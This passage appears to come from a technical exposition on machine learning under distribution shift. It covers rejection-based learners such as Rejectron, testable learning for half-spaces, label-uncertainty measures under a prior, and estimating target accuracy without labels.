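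The learner has to see target inputs before it decides what to reject. Otherwise, if h misclassifies even one input that the learner accepts, the target data may consist entirely of that input repeated. Spammers do something similar when they resend messages that got past a filter.

The algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to H:

1. Train h on the source sample. Since H contains the true rule, h can fit the sample perfectly.
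2. Look for a classifier c in H that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the target sample without having rejected those inputs. This is because the true rule is itself a candidate in step 2, and the algorithm would have found it if it disagreed with h any more than that. The algorithm never rejects an input in its source sample, so with enough data it rarely rejects new source inputs either. With m inputs from each domain, and v for the VC dimension of H, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the target error on accepted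 inputs is at most 2ε and the source rejection rate at most ε, where

ε = √(8v ln(2m) / m) + 8 ln(16/δ) / m.

For thresholds at 95% confidence, ε is about 0.094 with ten thousand inputs from each domain and 0.011 with a million.

In the earlier example, the source lies entirely below 0.9 and the target above it, so the learner could only guess between the thresholds t = 0.9 and t = 1. Rejectron finds that these two thresholds disagree on the whole target and rejects everything from 0.9 up. If only a tenth of the target were in that range, Rejectron would reject that tenth and could classify the rest.

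Rejectron does no better than other learners on the interleaved points. If h is "always 0", a threshold that agrees with h on every source point can output 1 on at most one target point, the one at 0. Rejectron therefore stops at once, rejects nothing, and is wrong on the entire target if the labels there are 1. The guarantee does not cover this case because rejection protects only against labelling rules in H, and no threshold labels the whole source 0 and the whole target 1. If we add the even-odd rule to H, Rejectron finds it in step 2 and rejects the whole target, even when the target labels are 0 and h was right.

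Goldwasser and colleagues say they overcome Ben-David and Urner's lower bound, but they also change the assumptions. In the two-halves construction, neither classifier in H fits the source, so the new guarantee does not apply. A class containing every split of X into halves would include the true rule, but its VC dimension is |X|/2, so the sample-size formula would require more examples than X has members.

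If H only nearly fits both domains, rejection becomes expensive. Suppose the learner knows that some member of H has an error of at most η in each domain. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is 0.1 for η = 0.01, ignoring constants. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the trade-off explicitly. A learner that may reject a fraction r of the source has a target error on accepted inputs of at most about

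(λ + S(h ≠ y)) / r.

If λ and the source error are both 0.01 and r is 0.1, this comes to 0.2. The first bound, without any rejection, gives 0.02 + d/2, which is lower whenever d is below 0.36.

### Rejecting the whole target sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner a coarser choice. It either accepts the target sample and returns a classifier, or rejects the sample altogether. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

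- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its target error is at most ε when some member of H is perfect in both domains, and at most a constant times λ, plus ε, in general.
- Completeness: if the source and target have the same input distribution, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. With unlimited computing time, a suitable learner could train on the source, estimate d, and accept if d is small. Its target error would then be at most about 2λ + ε, by the first bound. But the known algorithms for computing d take exponential time even for half-spaces, and Klivans and colleagues wanted a fast test.

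Their simplest algorithm is for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, so that a direction v is enough to specify one. Suppose the source inputs are standard normal in k dimensions. (The theorem covers any log-concave distribution with mean zero and the same variance in every direction.)

1. Learn a direction v from the labelled source data, with a source error of at most a constant times the lowest possible, plus ε.
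2. Test whether every half-space within a small angle θ of v disagrees with it on at most a constant times θ of the target sample. Reject if the test fails.
3. Otherwise accept and return the half-space with direction v.

To see why this works, let g be the half-space with joint error λ. On the source, g and v disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Two half-spaces at an angle θ disagree on normally distributed inputs with probability θ/π, so the angle between g and v must be small. If the test passes, a small angle also means little disagreement on the target. The target error of v is at most that of g plus this disagreement, so it is at most a constant times (λ + ε).

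In the plane, two half-spaces at an angle of 1.8 degrees disagree on a pair of thin wedges that hold 1% of the source. A target with half its inputs in those wedges would ruin the result, but the learner could detect this by counting the target points there. With many features, there are too many wedges to check, so the algorithm uses low-order moments, which are averages of products of a few features. It runs in polynomial time and needs on the order of k⁴/(ε²δ) target inputs.

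This test ignores half-spaces far from v, since they cannot be g unless λ is large. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, had already proposed a distance with a similar restriction, defined as the largest value of T(h ≠ g) − S(h ≠ g) over pairs of classifiers whose source errors are both at most r. Suppose a threshold at ½ labels two domains, one uniform from 0.49 to 0.51 and the other uniform from 0 to 1. The ordinary distance d is 1.96 in both directions. When the narrow domain is the source, it covers only 2% of the target, yet the localized distance is 0 for every r below ¼, because any threshold with such a low source error must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, where the source is denser than the target. In the other direction, with r = 0.001, the localized distance is 0.098. The resulting error bound still contains λ and holds only if r is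 above λ, so choosing r requires assuming an upper limit on λ.

The half-space algorithm is fast because it makes an assumption about the source distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such an assumption, rejecting whole samples is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a sample has told the target apart from the source, if only weakly. The paper's reduction repeats this on smaller and smaller regions until each region either passes the test or contains almost only source inputs or almost only target inputs. The new learner rejects the regions that contain almost only target inputs. An efficient method for half-spaces under every source distribution would therefore also solve a long-standing open problem, learning logical formulas that are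 ORs of ANDs. The difficulty disappears if the learner, before it sees the target, may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the model to regression, including simple neural networks. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends it to tests that must also accept when the input distribution is only moderately close to the expected one, which matters in practice because two real domains are never exactly alike.

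### Why a test of the inputs cannot replace λ

Klivans and colleagues prove that soundness has to depend on λ. Suppose the source and target have the same input distribution, and the target labels either match the source's or are all reversed. Completeness requires the learner to accept in both cases. By the two-labellings argument, a classifier with error at most ε in the first case has error at least 1 − ε in the second, where λ is 1. The constant multiplying λ must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε.

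Reversed labels violate covariate shift. The interleaved points satisfy it, and a recent version of the test shows clearly what happens there. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks for a classifier h, possibly randomized, such that for every f in H

T(h ≠ f) ≤ S(f ≠ y) + ε.

The learner can check this without target labels. Applied to the classifier g with joint error λ, it gives

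T(h ≠ y) ≤ T(g ≠ y) + T(h ≠ g) ≤ T(g ≠ y) + S(g ≠ y) + ε = λ + ε.

Earlier guarantees of this kind also contained the lowest source error in H, which Stavropoulos removes.

For the interleaved points, let h always output 0. A threshold that outputs 1 on j target points mislabels at least j − 1 source points, so the condition holds with ε = 1/N and the learner accepts. The target error of h is then at most λ + 1/N. If the target labels are all 0, this bound is 1/N and the actual error is 0. If they are all 1, the bound and the actual error are both 1. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but the learner cannot determine which bound applies.

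A stricter test could detect that every source point is odd and every target point even, and reject, but no test can do this for random splits. For example, two tasks could share the same trillion points, with ten thousand inputs drawn from each domain. In the first task, both domains are uniform over all the points and every label is 0. In the second, a random half of the points forms the source, with labels 0, and the other half forms the target, with labels 1. Both tasks satisfy covariate shift. When no point repeats in the samples, which is almost certain in both tasks, the data have the same distribution averaged over the splits. A complete learner must accept in the first task, so it will almost always accept in the second too. A classifier that is nearly perfect in the first task is wrong on nearly all of the target in the second.

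So the key assumption is that one member of H has low error in both domains. For the interleaved points, this assumption rules out the labels 1, as a smoothness assumption would. The test of the inputs checks whether d, or some substitute for it, is small enough for a low λ to be useful.

### Label uncertainty under a prior

A learner that is unwilling to assume a small λ can instead say how likely each labelling is. Dong and colleagues turn this into a measure of difficulty. Combined with the data, their known distribution over tasks (the prior) gives a posterior probability ρ(x) that the label at x is 1. The posterior target label uncertainty, U, is the entropy of that label, averaged over target inputs:

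U = average over x from T of [ρ(x) log₂(1/ρ(x)) + (1 − ρ(x)) log₂(1/(1 − ρ(x)))].

It ranges from 0 bits, when the data and the prior determine every target label, to 1 bit, when each label is equally likely to be either class.

The best learner's expected target error, e\*, is the average of the smaller of ρ(x) and 1 − ρ(x). Dong and colleagues prove that every learner's expected error e satisfies

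e ≥ U²/4 + e\*².

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which bounds U by the entropy of an event with probability e. That entropy is at most 2√(e(1 − e)), so U²/4 is at most e − e². Rearranging and using e ≥ e\* gives the result. For K > 2 labels, the bound is (U − 1)/log₂(K − 1).

With two labels, the bound is never stronger than e ≥ e\*, which holds by definition and needs the same posterior. U is still a reasonable summary of difficulty because e\* is also at most U/2, so a low U means the best learner does well on average under the prior.

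One of their examples shows that a distance can rank an easy task among the hardest. The source is uniform on a vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The target is uniform on a parallel segment of the same length, one unit to the right and centred at an unknown height c. The boundary between the labels is the line through the origin and the centre of the target segment, and the label 1 may lie above or below it. One labelled source example, anywhere except the origin, shows which side has the label 1, and the unlabelled target inputs show where the centre is. With a hundred target inputs, the learner's error is about 2% on average, and it goes to zero as n grows. Yet d has its maximum value of 2, because two classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target.

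The following table compares this task with the interleaved points, assuming unlimited data. As before, q is the prior probability that the target labels are all 1.

| Task | Distance d | U (bits) | Lowest expected target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interleaved points, N = 1000, q = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Interleaved points, N = 1000, q = 1/2 | 0.002 | 1 | 1/2 |

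The distance ranks the easiest task as the hardest and does not distinguish between the other two. U ranks all three correctly, but it uses information that the distance lacks. Under the prior in the first row, the boundary passes through the centre of the target. If the boundary's slope were unrelated to the target's position, the unlabelled inputs would not help to locate the boundary. In the other two rows, the data are identical, and the difference in U comes entirely from q.

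A wrong prior therefore produces a wrong U, and unlabelled data may not reveal the mistake. A learner that assumes q is 0.01 calculates an uncertainty of 0.08 bits even if every target label is 1. Averaging over a target sample gives a good estimate of U without full knowledge of the target distribution, but it also assumes that the prior is correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify a precise prior. They expect the method to be more useful when the relation between the domains is partly known, for example when two related graphical models describe the domains.

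### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy on the target is, in general, as hard as adapting it to the target. Even someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs completely can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions determine the probability of each target label given the input.

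With two labels, suppose ℓ and ℓ′ both give possible values for the probability of label 1 at each target input. The classifier that outputs 1 where ℓ is larger than ℓ′ and 0 elsewhere has higher accuracy under ℓ than under ℓ′. The difference is the average of |ℓ(x) − ℓ′(x)| over the target, which is positive unless the two functions agree on essentially the whole target.

The estimated accuracy of a classifier on target data can change considerably depending on whether we assume covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with normal distributions, but a medical test gives a simpler example. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. At the first hospital half the patients are ill, so 60% test positive, and a classifier that calls a patient ill after a positive test is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital 84% test positive.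 Under covariate shift, patients with the same test result are equally likely to be ill at both hospitals, and the classifier's accuracy at the second is 77%. Under label shift, the test has the same positive rates for ill and healthy patients as before, but 90% of the patients are now ill, and the accuracy is 88%. The test results alone fit both assumptions, so they do not show whether accuracy has gone up or down.

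Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of held-out source inputs above it equals the classifier's source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same cut-off. Across image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, so confidence is evidently informative under many natural shifts. Work on such estimators has continued, for example in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023), but the impossibility result applies to every method that uses only these data. On the interleaved points, any such method must give the classifier "always 0" the same estimate whether its true accuracy is 100% or zero.
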